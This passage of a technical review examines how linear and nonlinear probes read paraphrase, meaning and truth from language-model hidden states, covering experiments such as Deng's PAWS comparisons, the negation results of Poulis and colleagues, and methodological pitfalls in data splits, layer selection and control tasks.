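- *Products and differences* is a linear probe on h₁ ⊙ h₂ and |h₁ − h₂|, which multiply and subtract the two vectors number by number. PCA first reduces the vectors to fewer dimensions.
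- *Late fusion* is a linear probe on h₁ and h₂ placed end to end.
- *Joint pass* puts both sentences in one context, labelled A and B, and trains a linear probe on the last token.

Deng trained the probes on 600 to 2,000 pairs, chose their settings on a second set and tested them on a third. As a control, Deng replaced sentence B in the joint pass with a random sentence from the same set. The table gives the AUC for English at the layer where the joint pass worked best.

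| Model | Cosine | Products and differences | Late fusion | Joint pass | Joint pass, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.569 | 0.557 | 0.493 | 0.938 | 0.473 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.614 | 0.615 | 0.541 | 0.950 | 0.496 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.553 | 0.563 | 0.508 | 0.915 | 0.499 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.530 | 0.514 | 0.473 | 0.897 | 0.542 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.521 | 0.566 | 0.513 | 0.756 | 0.457 |

For Llama 3, Mistral and the Qwen2.5 models with at least 1.5 billion parameters, the joint pass scored between 0.90 and 0.96. Llama 3 and Mistral did this well even though their direct yes-or-no answers were only slightly better than guessing. Picking the layer by its joint score favors the joint pass, but the other methods stayed near chance at every layer, so this choice cannot explain the gap between them and the joint pass.

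Deng also tested 19 dedicated encoders, models trained to produce sentence vectors. Most had an AUC between 0.55 and 0.65, and the best reached 0.701. But processing the sentences together is not enough by itself. Of six rerankers, models trained to score two texts together, three scored 0.89 to 0.94 and the other three only 0.55 to 0.64. The weaker ones had learned to judge whether a passage is relevant to a query, rather than whether two sentences mean the same.

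The shuffled control shows that the high joint scores don't come from the format or the first sentence alone. They could still come from traces of how someone made the pair, because shuffling destroys those too. Transfer between datasets is a better test for this. A joint probe trained only on Quora questions, which people wrote without any word swapping, scored between 0.70 and 0.85 on PAWS. Training on PAWS and testing on Quora gave scores of 0.72 to 0.75. The joint probes therefore detect something that both datasets share, but part of their success is specific to one dataset.

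### Why late fusion could not succeed

Deng treats late fusion as an upper limit on what two separate vectors can offer, but it is a poor test of whether two things are the same. A linear probe on two concatenated vectors computes

w₁ · h₁ + w₂ · h₂ + b

which is one score for the first sentence, one for the second and a constant. Neither score depends on the other sentence.

Suppose sentences can have only two meanings, and each vector encodes its sentence's meaning perfectly as +1 or −1. The probe multiplies the first code by u and the second by v, then adds the results. We can ignore the probe's constant term because it doesn't affect the ranking.

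| Codes | Same meaning? | Late-fusion score | Product of the codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | Yes | u + v | +1 |
| −1, −1 | Yes | −(u + v) | +1 |
| +1, −1 | No | u − v | −1 |
| −1, +1 | No | −(u − v) | −1 |

AUC compares each same-meaning pair with each different-meaning pair, which makes four comparisons. If u + v is larger in magnitude than u − v, one same-meaning pair ranks above both different-meaning pairs and the other ranks below both, so two comparisons are correct. If u − v is larger, both same-meaning pairs rank between the different-meaning pairs, and two comparisons are again correct. Ties count as half and give the same total. The AUC is therefore 0.5 for any u and v, although the product of the codes would separate the pairs perfectly.

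The AUC is still 0.5 for longer codes as long as reversing every sign in both codes gives an equally likely pair with the same label, because the scores of both groups are then spread symmetrically around the constant. We would therefore expect late fusion to score near chance whether the vectors encode meaning perfectly or not at all. More training data can't fix this, and late fusion still scored only 0.52 to 0.58 with 49,000 pairs.

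Late fusion is still useful as a control because it can detect cues within single sentences, such as awkward phrasing left by a word swap. Its low scores suggest that such cues contribute little in Deng's PAWS data.

Deng's results on duplicate questions fit this explanation. On Quora pairs with matched overlap, late fusion scored 0.72–0.77. Deng attributes this to shared topics, but a sum of two separate scores cannot detect a shared topic or a shared meaning. The scores more likely arise because some kinds of question have duplicates more often than others. Deng then built a version in which every first question appears twice, once with a duplicate and once without, so that the first question no longer predicts the label. Late fusion fell to 0.55–0.60, and the remaining signal could come from cues in the second question. The joint pass also fell, from 0.88–0.91 to 0.80–0.83, but stayed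 well above cosine, which scored 0.58–0.62.

The same problem affects part of the role-swap study by Denning and colleagues. Their linear classifiers mostly received the difference h₁ − h₂, and w · (h₁ − h₂) = w · h₁ − w · h₂, which again compares one score per sentence. Their low accuracy on hidden states is therefore weak evidence that the states lack information about who did what to whom. The same argument applies to concatenated attention weights, so it is unclear how this kind of classifier reached 0.79 on them. The problem does not affect the study's cosine comparisons.

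### What the other methods show

Without late fusion, the remaining evidence against separate vectors comes from cosine similarity and from the probes that can combine the two vectors. Cosine similarity clearly fails on these pairs. Averaging the token vectors instead of using the last one raised its score only to 0.57–0.64, so the choice of sentence vector is not the main reason it fails.

The probe on products and differences can detect sameness, so its low scores are stronger evidence than those of late fusion. But it multiplies only matching coordinates. If the meaning is encoded as x₁ + x₂ in one sentence and y₁ + y₂ in the other, their product is x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + x₁y₂ + x₂y₁, and the probe receives only the first two terms. PCA may also discard directions that matter for meaning but vary little. A fairer linear method would first learn which directions to compare, as Nikolaev and Padó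 did with human ratings.

A small neural network can learn such combinations with enough examples. A network given both sentence vectors scored 0.47 to 0.56, near chance, with 1,200 training pairs, and 0.72 to 0.75 with 49,000. Deng also trained a small transformer on the separately computed hidden states of all tokens. It stayed near chance up to 20,000 pairs, but with the full 49,000 it reached about 0.70 for four of the language models and 0.87 for Qwen2.5-14B. Processing the sentences separately therefore preserves at least some of the information needed to recognise a paraphrase. Scores rose between the two largest training sets, so we don't know how much higher they would go with more data.

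The joint probe needed only about 1,200 pairs, but it had less to learn. In a joint pass, a language model with billions of parameters compares the sentences, and the probe only has to read the result. With separate vectors, the probe has to learn to compare sentences from scratch. The difference in training data therefore partly reflects how hard it is to learn the comparison, as well as what the vectors contain. Deng therefore limits the claim to what trained probes can access.

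Other ways of extracting vectors might also make the task easier. *ReverseEOL* (2026) improves sentence vectors from Llama 2 without changing the model. It combines each vector with one computed from the same text in reverse order, which lets the model process early words in the context of later ones. The gains were measured on general similarity and embedding benchmarks and may not carry over to word-swapped pairs.

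Training the encoder itself has a much larger effect. Deng fine-tuned three dedicated encoders on PAWS, then tested their cosine similarities on both kinds of pairs.

| Encoder | PAWS, after training | Quora, before training | Quora, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 0.871 | 0.813 | 0.701 |
| BGE-small | 0.884 | 0.824 | 0.739 |
| BGE-base | 0.930 | 0.829 | 0.693 |

Separate vectors can therefore represent the distinctions that PAWS tests if the encoders are trained to make them. But this training made the encoders less useful in general. They got worse on Quora pairs, and their rank correlation with human similarity ratings fell from 0.87–0.90 to 0.61–0.62. Deng concludes that the encoders learned a rule specific to PAWS instead of a general representation of meaning.

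Using separate vectors may contribute to the poor transfer, but it is probably not the only cause. After similar training, a version of MiniLM that processes both sentences together scored 0.906 on PAWS but only 0.651 on Quora pairs, lower than any of the three encoders. The narrow training data could explain the poor transfer in both kinds of model.

Zhang and colleagues found in 2019 that more training data helped a model that encodes each sentence separately more than it helped BERT, which processed both sentences together. The first model was an older type of network, and its two sentence vectors were compared by cosine. Training it first on 656,000 automatically labelled pairs raised its accuracy on Wikipedia pairs from 71.1% to 80.8%. The same extra training raised BERT's accuracy only from 90.4% to 91.9%.

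### Sharing a topic and sharing a meaning

These failures are compatible with DeepSeek-V3's recall of 0.85 in paraphrase retrieval. The wrong candidates in that test were mostly unrelated sentences, so a vector that represents only the topic can do well. Rejecting a near-copy requires a representation of how the parts of the sentence relate to each other.

Suppose a sentence vector has three perpendicular parts: one of length 3 for the topic, one of length 1 for the wording and one of length 0.5 for who did what to whom. Its squared length is 9 + 1 + 0.25 = 10.25. A paraphrase with entirely different wording matches the topic and the roles, so its cosine with the original is 9.25 / 10.25 = 0.90. A role swap matches the topic and the wording but reverses the role part, so its cosine is 9.75 / 10.25 = 0.95. Sentences on other topics have cosines near 0. Ranked by cosine, the paraphrase would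 come above thousands of unrelated sentences but below the role swap.

Matching the overlap removes the role swap's advantage on average, but wording's contribution to the cosine still varies from pair to pair. In this example, the cosine changes by 0.10 between no match in wording and a complete match, but by only 0.05 when the roles are reversed. Variation in wording can therefore hide the difference in meaning, even though the vectors encode the roles perfectly.

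Deng demonstrated the difference with two simulated question-answering systems that look up the entry closest to a query. With ordinary Quora questions, cosine similarity ranked the right entry first 86% of the time. The second system's database held PAWS sentences, some of which had a word-swapped twin with a different meaning. When the right entry had such a twin, cosine similarity found it only 47% of the time. For another 300 queries, the database contained the twin but no correct entry, and the system returned a high-confidence answer to 99% of them.

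A joint probe trained on PAWS chose the right entry 83% of the time when a twin was present. On the Quora questions, it was right only 43% of the time, half as often as cosine. The wrong candidates there differ from the query in how broad or specific they are, which the probe's training on swapped words didn't cover. Combining both methods worked best in the database with twins, where the right entry came first for 90% of all queries.

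### Which changes of meaning do separate vectors register?

PAWS mainly tests changes in word order. Michail, Clematide and Opitz (2024), in *PARAPHRASUS*, warn that results on a single paraphrase dataset can leave it unclear how well a model understands meaning. Separate vectors do much better when a change of meaning involves a new word.

Michail, Clematide and Sennrich (2025), in *Examining Multilingual Embedding Models Cross-Lingually Through LLM-Generated Adversarial Examples*, asked GPT-4 for four misleading near-copies of each sentence in a set of German and French news translations. One near-copy turns a European election into a German federal one. Five dedicated encoders had to match the original sentence with its true translation. Their average accuracy ranged from 87% to 94%, compared with 20% for guessing. The test removes the usual advantage of near-copies, because the original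 is in another language and shares few words with any candidate. But most of the near-copies replace words, so the results are weak evidence about how the encoders handle roles. Changing a name lowered the similarity more than changing any other type of word.

Negation is harder to judge, partly because the results depend heavily on word overlap. In a small single-author preprint, *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) compared instructions and hypotheses with their paraphrases and reversals. When the reversals stayed close to the original wording and the paraphrases did not, cosine similarity ranked every reversal closer to the original than every paraphrase in 13 of 18 tests. When overlap was matched, the two best of nine encoder configurations tended to rank paraphrases above reversals, with AUCs of 0.79 to 0.90. These are much higher than most of Deng's results for dedicated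 encoders, perhaps because a reversal often introduces a new word, such as "administer" in place of "withhold". But each group had only ten pairs, and the 95% interval for the best result runs from 0.73 to 1.

Two sentences can mean the same even if only one contains a negation. "The shop is not closed" means the same as "The shop is open", while "The shop is not open" means the opposite. SemAntoNeg, a test set from 2022, uses such negated antonyms to check whether a model can pick the paraphrase over the negated original. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) reweights existing sentence vectors for this task, which improved accuracy by about 4 to 5 points and lowered the correlation with human similarity ratings by about 1%. The vectors therefore already contained some information about negation, but ordinary cosine similarity gave it too little weight.

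To find out which changes in meaning sentence vectors handle poorly, researchers need near-copies that differ from the original in one known way. *Sentence Smith* (2025) describes a method that converts a sentence into a graph of its meaning, changes one part of the graph (for instance, by adding a negation), and generates a new sentence from the changed graph. A separate model then checks that the meaning has changed as intended.

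Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, sorted near-copies by type and tested them at every layer. In one example, the original sentence is "A child holds a spoon and looks at a cupcake." The paraphrase says the child looks at a cupcake while holding a spoon, and the near-copy says the child looks at the spoon and holds the cupcake. A layer passes if the original and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the near-copy. If the three distances were random, a layer would pass a third of the time.

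Two recent dedicated sentence encoders, based on Qwen3 and Gemma 3, almost always placed the paraphrase closer to the original than a near-copy that named a different person or place. They did much worse when the near-copy changed only an attribute, such as a color, or a relation, such as who does what. Base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 also often placed the near-copy closer, even in their upper layers. Averaging the token vectors generally worked better than using the last token's vector.

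With averaged token vectors, these language models often did worst at a relative depth of about 0.4 to 0.6 and recovered only in later layers. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 matched translations best at roughly that middle depth. The results may conflict less than they seem to, because the models differ and Gemma3-12b had already shown a dip in paraphrase similarity. But matching a sentence with its translation among unrelated sentences is a different task from rejecting a near-copy, and the best layer for one may be poor for the other.

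## How should a probe on these representations be trained and checked?

Researchers should train a simple classifier on some items and test it on others, keeping all wordings of an item in the same set. They should choose the layer without looking at the test data, and compare the probe's score with that of a classifier trained only on the words. They should also check whether the probe gives the same answer for every wording of an item. Without these precautions, high accuracy can come from memorised items or from words that correlate with the label.

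### Training a linear probe

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 statements of fact, half of them true, in five wordings each. To find out whether a model's hidden states separate the true statements from the false ones, the researcher runs the model on every sentence and takes one sentence vector h from one layer. The label y is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. Logistic regression, the most common linear probe, turns the vector into a probability that the statement is true:

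p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Here w has one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. If h = (2, −1), w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1, the sum in the exponent is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and p is 0.82. Training finds the w and b that minimise

−Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ|w|²

The sum is large when the probe gives the correct labels a low probability. The last term, an L2 penalty, discourages large weights, and λ sets its strength. Because the penalty depends on the scale of the numbers in h, researchers usually standardise each one using its average and spread. In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) calculated the averages and spreads from the training data alone, so that the test data could not influence the probe.

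A linear probe with 4,096 weights can perfectly fit almost any labelling of 4,000 training sentences, even a random one. Only its accuracy on new sentences shows whether it has found a pattern.

### What a more powerful probe costs

Nonlinear probes are usually small neural networks with one or two layers between the vector and the answer. They can combine the vector's numbers in ways that a weighted sum cannot, as the earlier example of noun order and the passive voice required.

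The drawback is that a powerful probe may compute the answer itself rather than detect what the model has computed. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if a representation preserves all the information in the input, a sufficiently powerful probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. For example, the token vectors before the first layer preserve every word, so a probe as large as a language model could learn to classify sentences as true or false from them, even though the model under study has not yet processed the sentences.

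A linear probe succeeds only if the information can be recovered by weighing and adding the representation's values, so when it fails, the information may still be there in another form. It therefore makes sense to report a nonlinear probe as well and compare their scores, which are often close. In *When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, 2026), probes on Llama 3 hidden states ranked stories by whether they illustrate the same proverb. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, a small neural network scored 0.351, a linear probe 0.347 and plain cosine similarity 0.324.

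### Choosing the layer and the sentence vector

Researchers often train one probe per layer and report the best. If they pick that layer by its test score, the reported score tends to be too high. With 200 test facts, chance alone typically shifts an accuracy of 90% by about two percentage points. If chance affected each layer independently, the best of 32 equally good layers would score about four points too high. Neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, so the real error is smaller. Researchers can easily avoid it by choosing the layer using facts outside the test set.

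The layer to probe should be chosen using development data, separate from the training and test data. *LUMOS* (2026) trains a logistic regression on every layer to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, then keeps the layer with the highest AUC on a development set. *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication* (2026) compares layers by fitting probes on 800 groups of training examples and scoring them on another 200, without using the test set.

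The choice between the last token and an average can be made in the same way, because neither is always better. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) compares them on environmental, social and governance topics. The last token worked best for the environmental task. Max pooling worked best for the other two. It takes the largest value in each dimension across all tokens, so it keeps signals that appear in only a few of them. In *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026), averages gave better directions for a text's language than last tokens. The paper's explanation is that the last token is sensitive to its position and to punctuation.

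Because of this sensitivity, the last hidden states of "The dog bit the man" and "The man was bitten by the dog" differ partly due to their final words. Ending every sentence with the same token reduces this problem. Averaging hidden states across tokens also reduces it, but can dilute a signal that only a few tokens carry. Researchers should train the probe on the same kind of vector they will use it on. As *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) notes, hidden states at earlier tokens have their own averages and spread, so a direction estimated at the last token may not suit them.

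### Keeping all wordings of an item together

The most damaging mistake is to split the data by sentence. Suppose the researcher with 1,000 facts in five wordings puts a random 80% of the sentences in the training set and 20% in the test set. The chance that a test sentence's four other wordings are all in the test set too is 0.2⁴ = 0.0016, so 99.8% of test sentences have at least one other wording in the training set. A probe could then succeed by remembering which facts were labelled true.

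This leak is worst in the paraphrase-invariant layers. Paraphrases have nearly identical vectors there, so a probe that has memorised the label for one wording will give the others the same label. It could score well even if the labels had been assigned to the facts at random. Splitting the data by sentence would therefore make these layers appear to encode any property we tested.

When siblings have opposite labels, the leak lowers the score instead. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) describes a probe meant to tell preferred replies from rejected ones. For 74% of the test replies, the other reply from the same pair was in the training data with the opposite label. The probe scored 21.75%, far below chance, because it tended to give a test reply its partner's label. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026), a similar mistake gave an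 accuracy of 0.244 at one layer, compared with 0.56 after a correct split. A near-copy with a changed meaning, such as a role swap, should therefore stay on the same side of the split as the original and its paraphrases. A simple check is that no group appears on both sides.

Facts can also share words. If several statements mention Canberra, the probe may learn something about the name. Diera and Scherp studied pairs such as "happy" and "sad", and let no word appear in both the training and test data. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) does the same and also counts different forms of a word as one, so "body" in the training set excludes "bodies" from the test set.

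Holding out larger groups makes the test harder. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, and scored them by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. All the representations scored between 0.48 and 0.89 with a random split, but below zero with a whole continent held out. Extrapolating to an unseen continent is hard for any probe, but the result shows that a probe's success on new items can depend on having trained on similar ones.

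### Test sets that separate wording from meaning

A correct split does not help if the same words predict the label in both training and test data. Suppose half the statements contain "not", and 90% of these are false, while 90% of the others are true. A probe that only detects "not" will be right 90% of the time, even on new facts.

The solution is a test set in which wording and label are independent. If negated and plain statements are each true half the time, the "not" detector scores 50%. If the test contains only true statements with "not" and false ones without it, the detector scores 0%. A probe that follows truth should do well on all three tests.

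*Structured but Silent* (2026) uses such a test for probes that predict which capabilities a request requires. Its 220 deceptive requests contain surface cues that point to the wrong answer. The probe on Llama 3.1 correctly predicted the property that each request was designed to disguise 79% of the time, while three classifiers that used only the text scored about 62%. This is better evidence than a high score on ordinary requests, though a probe could still rely on a cue that the deceptive requests left intact.

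Diera and Scherp's probes had to recognise whether one word is more general or more specific than another, as in "The word animal relates to dog". The researchers then swapped the two words, which also switched the correct label. For relations labelled as more specific, accuracy on Llama 3.1 fell from 0.89 to 0.65. For unrelated pairs, whose label stays the same, it remained at 0.91. The probe had therefore learned something about the direction of the relation, but it also relied on which words occurred or where they stood.

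### What can the text alone predict?

Even without a special test set, researchers can train a classifier on the text itself and compare it with the probe. The simplest such classifier uses a bag of words, which counts the words and ignores their order. A common variant, TF-IDF, gives rare words more weight.

Several recent probing papers include such baselines. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) predicts which of six levels of thinking a prompt calls for. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) includes a probe for whether a question is about a time after the model's training data ends. McGovern and colleagues ranked passages in Augustine's sermons by whether they form a rhetorical parallel, with a baseline that used only the distance between the passages in the text.

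| What the probe predicts | Score without hidden states | Score of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Level of thinking | 73% | 90% |
| Before or after the end of the training data | 94–95% | 98% |
| Rhetorical parallels (1 = perfect ranking) | 0.98 | 0.93 |

The 98% is weak evidence because the year mentioned in a question nearly always reveals the label. In the sermons, parallel passages tend to be close together, and the distance between them predicts the label better than the hidden states do. The 17-point gap in the first row is stronger evidence that the hidden states add something. But a bag of words ignores word order and treats synonyms as unrelated, so a probe can beat it without using the meaning of whole sentences. Static word vectors, which give each word the same vector in every context, are a harder baseline to beat.

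An average over all labels can also hide exceptions. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) uses probes to recognise steps in a model's written reasoning. In all three models, the probes did better overall than classifiers given only the text. But for steps that break a problem into parts, the text classifiers did slightly better by one measure, because models use stock phrases to introduce such steps.

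### Baselines from the model itself

Two further baselines show how much of a probe's score comes from the network's processing. One is an untrained model, as in the comparisons of layers. Only the part of the score above this baseline can be due to the model's training. The other is layer 0, the token vectors before any attention.

Barenholtz's results show that a layer-0 baseline can be misleadingly low. For Llama 2, a probe for a historical figure's year of death had an R² of 0.31 at layer 0 and 0.78 at the chosen layer. But most names consist of several tokens, and the layer-0 vector represented only the last. Averaging the input vectors of all the tokens raised the baseline to 0.52, so a large part of the apparent gain came from information in the rest of the name.

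Longer vectors give a probe more weights, which can raise its score even if the vectors contain no better information. To make comparisons fair, Barenholtz used PCA to reduce each representation to 300 numbers, the length of the static word vectors in the study. Llama 2's score for latitude fell only from 0.88 to 0.86, so its lead over the static vectors did not depend on its longer vectors. PCA has to be fitted on the training data alone, or information about the test set leaks into the probe.

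### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks to measure how much a probe can learn by memorising. They studied probes that predict each word's part of speech from the representations of ELMo, an older language model. For the control task, they gave each distinct word the same random label everywhere it occurred. A probe can only learn these labels by recognising the words and memorising a label for each. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

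| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network gained 0.1 points on the real task and more than 20 on the control task. Its extra capacity therefore mostly helped it memorise. Limiting the network to 10 hidden units improved selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off inputs or units during training, did not reliably help.

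Selectivity can expose a probe that memorises, but not one that uses a misleading cue. The "not" detector, for example, would have high selectivity, because it does well on the real labels and could not learn a random label for each word. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore goes too far in taking high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property.

A low selectivity score can also mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that uses a prompt as the probe. The method scored 74% on the control task, which made it appear the least selective, although the paper's other tests had indicated the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on a control task must come from the probe, because even a simple probe can learn random labels if the vectors make each word easy to recognise. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic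 Structure* (2020) adds that control tasks are unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task gives it the same label every time, which favours memorisation.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers an alternative that measures how briefly the labels can be described using the representation. Labels that follow an easily learned pattern need a shorter description, so the measure accounts for the effort of learning.

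Control tasks need adjusting for paraphrases. If each fact gets a random label that all its wordings share, a probe tested on new facts will score no better than chance, however powerful it is. The random labels must be assigned to something that appears in both the training and test data, such as the sentence pattern or the last word.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will help when copied into another run. Earlier hidden states help more often, so a probe could succeed by detecting position. To check for this, one control gives each position a random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main results had a higher AUC with the real labels than with the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.28 for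 Llama 3.1. For paraphrases, shuffling labels among facts with the same sentence pattern would show how much of a probe's score comes from the pattern alone.

### Accuracy and consistency

A probe can be accurate on average and still change its answer when someone rewords a sentence. Suppose it is right 90% of the time on each of five wordings. If its errors are independent, it is right on all five wordings for only 0.9⁵ = 59% of facts. That share is 90% if it always fails on the same facts, and 50% if it never fails on the same fact twice. Average accuracy cannot distinguish these cases, so researchers should also report how often the probe is right on every wording.

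Consistency alone isn't enough either, because a probe that labels every statement true is perfectly consistent but right only half the time in the example.

Average accuracy can stay the same even when many individual decisions change. *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?* (2025) tests methods that decide when a model should decline to answer a question. When blank space was added to the prompt, one method's accuracy stayed at about 63%, but the share of questions it declined fell from 99% to 81%, so its decisions on at least 18% of the questions must have changed.

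Shared errors also make results less certain than they would be with the same number of independent sentences. The 1,000 test sentences in the example come from 200 facts. If the probe gives the same answer to every wording of a fact, the standard error of a 90% accuracy is 2.1 percentage points, not 0.9. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) handles a similar problem by resampling whole questions instead of individual answers to calculate its confidence intervals.

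### Is the layer with the closest paraphrases the best one to probe?

A layer with a worse paraphrase score could have the better probe, because closeness between paraphrases depends on the whole vector and a linear probe needs only one useful direction. Where the vectors for paraphrases are almost identical, those for true and false versions of a fact might be almost identical too.

Diera and Scherp found a contrast of this kind. In the middle layers of Llama 3.1, the vectors of paired words had cosine similarities close to 1, whether the words were synonyms, antonyms or unrelated. Yet a probe recognised antonym pairs with an accuracy of up to 0.98. The comparison is imperfect because they measured cosine similarity without the sentences they used for the probes. Crowding could also explain the high cosines.

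The most accurate layer isn't always the best choice either. Hewitt and Liang found that probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 versus 31.4). They suggest that probes could read each word's identity more easily from the first layer. Rizwan and colleagues found that in more recent models, linear probes have the most trouble identifying the input token in roughly the middle half of the network. A probe there has less direct access to the exact words, which is a reason to prefer a middle layer when two layers are about equally accurate.

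In practice, the two kinds of best layer are often close together. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou et al., 2026) reports over 54,000 evaluations of nine Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models on 24 text classification tasks in 31 languages. On average, the best relative depth was between 0.5 and 0.7, which includes the depth where DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 matched translations best. But these averages don't show which layer is best for a particular property, such as who did what to whom.

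### Which part of a layer should the probe read?

Most probes use the hidden state at the end of a layer, but a layer also produces intermediate vectors. The layer first adds the output of attention to the hidden state. A normalisation step then rescales each token's vector to a standard size before a feedforward network processes it. Odonnat and colleagues tested eight such locations in each layer.

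Compared with the last layer's hidden state, the hidden state at a relative depth of 0.6 improved accuracy by about 0.5 percentage points on average, and the normalised vector at the same depth improved it by 2.4 points. Choosing the best location separately for each model gave a gain of about 2.9 points, but the researchers used the test results to make those choices. They also chose the normalised vector and the depth of 0.6 after seeing which locations did best on the same benchmark, so the 2.4-point gain may be slightly too high.

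Normalisation may help because Odonnat and colleagues averaged the token vectors, and normalising makes all tokens count about equally instead of letting those with long vectors dominate the average. It probably does not add information, since it mainly changes a vector's length. If averaging explains the advantage, the advantage could be smaller for probes that use only the last token.

Diera and Scherp compared the outputs of attention and the feedforward network with the full hidden state, which was usually the best of the three. They did not test normalised vectors. For a study of paraphrases, the full hidden state is the easiest to compare with earlier work, and the normalised vector is worth testing on the development set too.

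## Do probes keep working when the wording changes?

Probes keep working after some changes of wording but not others. In the middle layers of Llama 3.1, a probe trained on simple true and false statements also works on negated statements, but in earlier layers it mislabels nearly all of them. Changing the prompt around a statement can also make a probe fail, even when the statement stays the same.

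Some researchers train a probe on one wording and test it on another, which shows whether that probe still works. Others train a new probe on the reworded sentences, which shows whether the hidden states still separate the two classes. If rewording moves the information to a different direction, the old probe fails but a new one succeeds.

### Middle layers as general-purpose features

In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) used the hidden states of every layer directly as sentence vectors. They tested them on 32 tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, a standard collection for comparing sentence vectors. Ten tasks involve classifying texts, for example by emotion or by what a bank customer wants. Twelve involve comparing two texts, for example to find duplicate questions. The models included Pythia, Llama 3, BERT and Mamba.

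In nearly every task, some intermediate layer outperformed the last layer. The average gain ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle, so the middle layers are a good default for a probe. The average gain is weaker evidence about rewording, because it combines the twelve comparison tasks with twenty others, and a classifier can do well on those twenty if its training and test texts use similar language.

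Skean and colleagues also measured how much each layer's vectors change when the text changes slightly. They made two damaged copies of each text by splitting words, altering random letters and adding keyboard slips, so that "quick brown" could become "quDUk b rown". One of their scores, InfoNCE, measures how well one copy's vector picks out the other copy of the same text from among N texts. Let s(aᵢ, bⱼ) be the similarity between the first copy of text i and the second copy of text j. In its usual form, the score is

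−(1/N) Σᵢ log [exp s(aᵢ, bᵢ) / Σⱼ exp s(aᵢ, bⱼ)]

This score is close to 0 if every vector is far more similar to its partner than to any other vector, and log N if all the similarities are equal. A layer that gave every text the same vector would therefore get a bad score. Two other scores, LiDAR and DiME, also compare matched copies with unmatched ones, but for these two, higher values mean more stability.

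In Pythia-410M, all three scores were strongly related to task performance across layers. Performance rose with InfoNCE and fell with the other two, so the layers with the best features were apparently the ones whose vectors changed *more* under typos. This is a single small model, and a typo is very different from a paraphrase. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about attributing the success of middle layers to a general insensitivity to surface changes.

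### Truth probes and negation

Negation is a useful test, though it isn't paraphrase, because one added word reverses a statement's truth value. Early results on truth probes were mixed. Marks and Tegmark reported that a linear truth direction carried over to new topics and sentence structures, while Levinstein and Herrmann found that another type of truth probe failed on negated versions of its training statements.

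The choice of layer explains much of this disagreement, according to more recent experiments. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a linear probe on each layer of the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, using the last token of statements like "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4 on, the probes were almost perfect on new statements of this kind. On negated statements like "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the same probes had an AUC close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, meaning that they ranked nearly every false statement above nearly every true one. The probes on the middle layers worked well on both kinds of statement.

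An AUC of 0 is what we would expect from a probe that detects whether the city belongs to the country. This is the same as truth in a plain statement and the exact opposite in a negated one. To see how the result can change with depth, let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. Suppose the hidden state contains two numbers:

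- t × g, which follows truth in both kinds of statement;
- t × p × q, which follows truth in plain statements and reverses in negated ones.

In the training data p is always +1, so both numbers predict the label, and the probe gives them weights roughly proportional to g and q. Its score is t × g² + t × p × q². For a negated statement p is −1 and the score is t × (g² − q²), so the probe is right if g is larger than q, wrong if q is larger, and at chance if they are equal.

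Poulis and colleagues measured the two components using a method that Bürger and others introduced in 2024. At layer 7, the component that reverses under negation accounted for about 0.38 of the variance related to truth, and the stable one for about 0.1. At layer 12 they were equal at about 0.33, and in later layers the stable component was larger. If we treat these shares as q² and g², the formula predicts wrong answers at layer 7, guesses at layer 12 and correct answers in later layers, which is roughly what happened. The formula also suggests that negating half the training statements would help, because the reversing component would then agree with the label only half the time and the probe would have to rely on the stable one.

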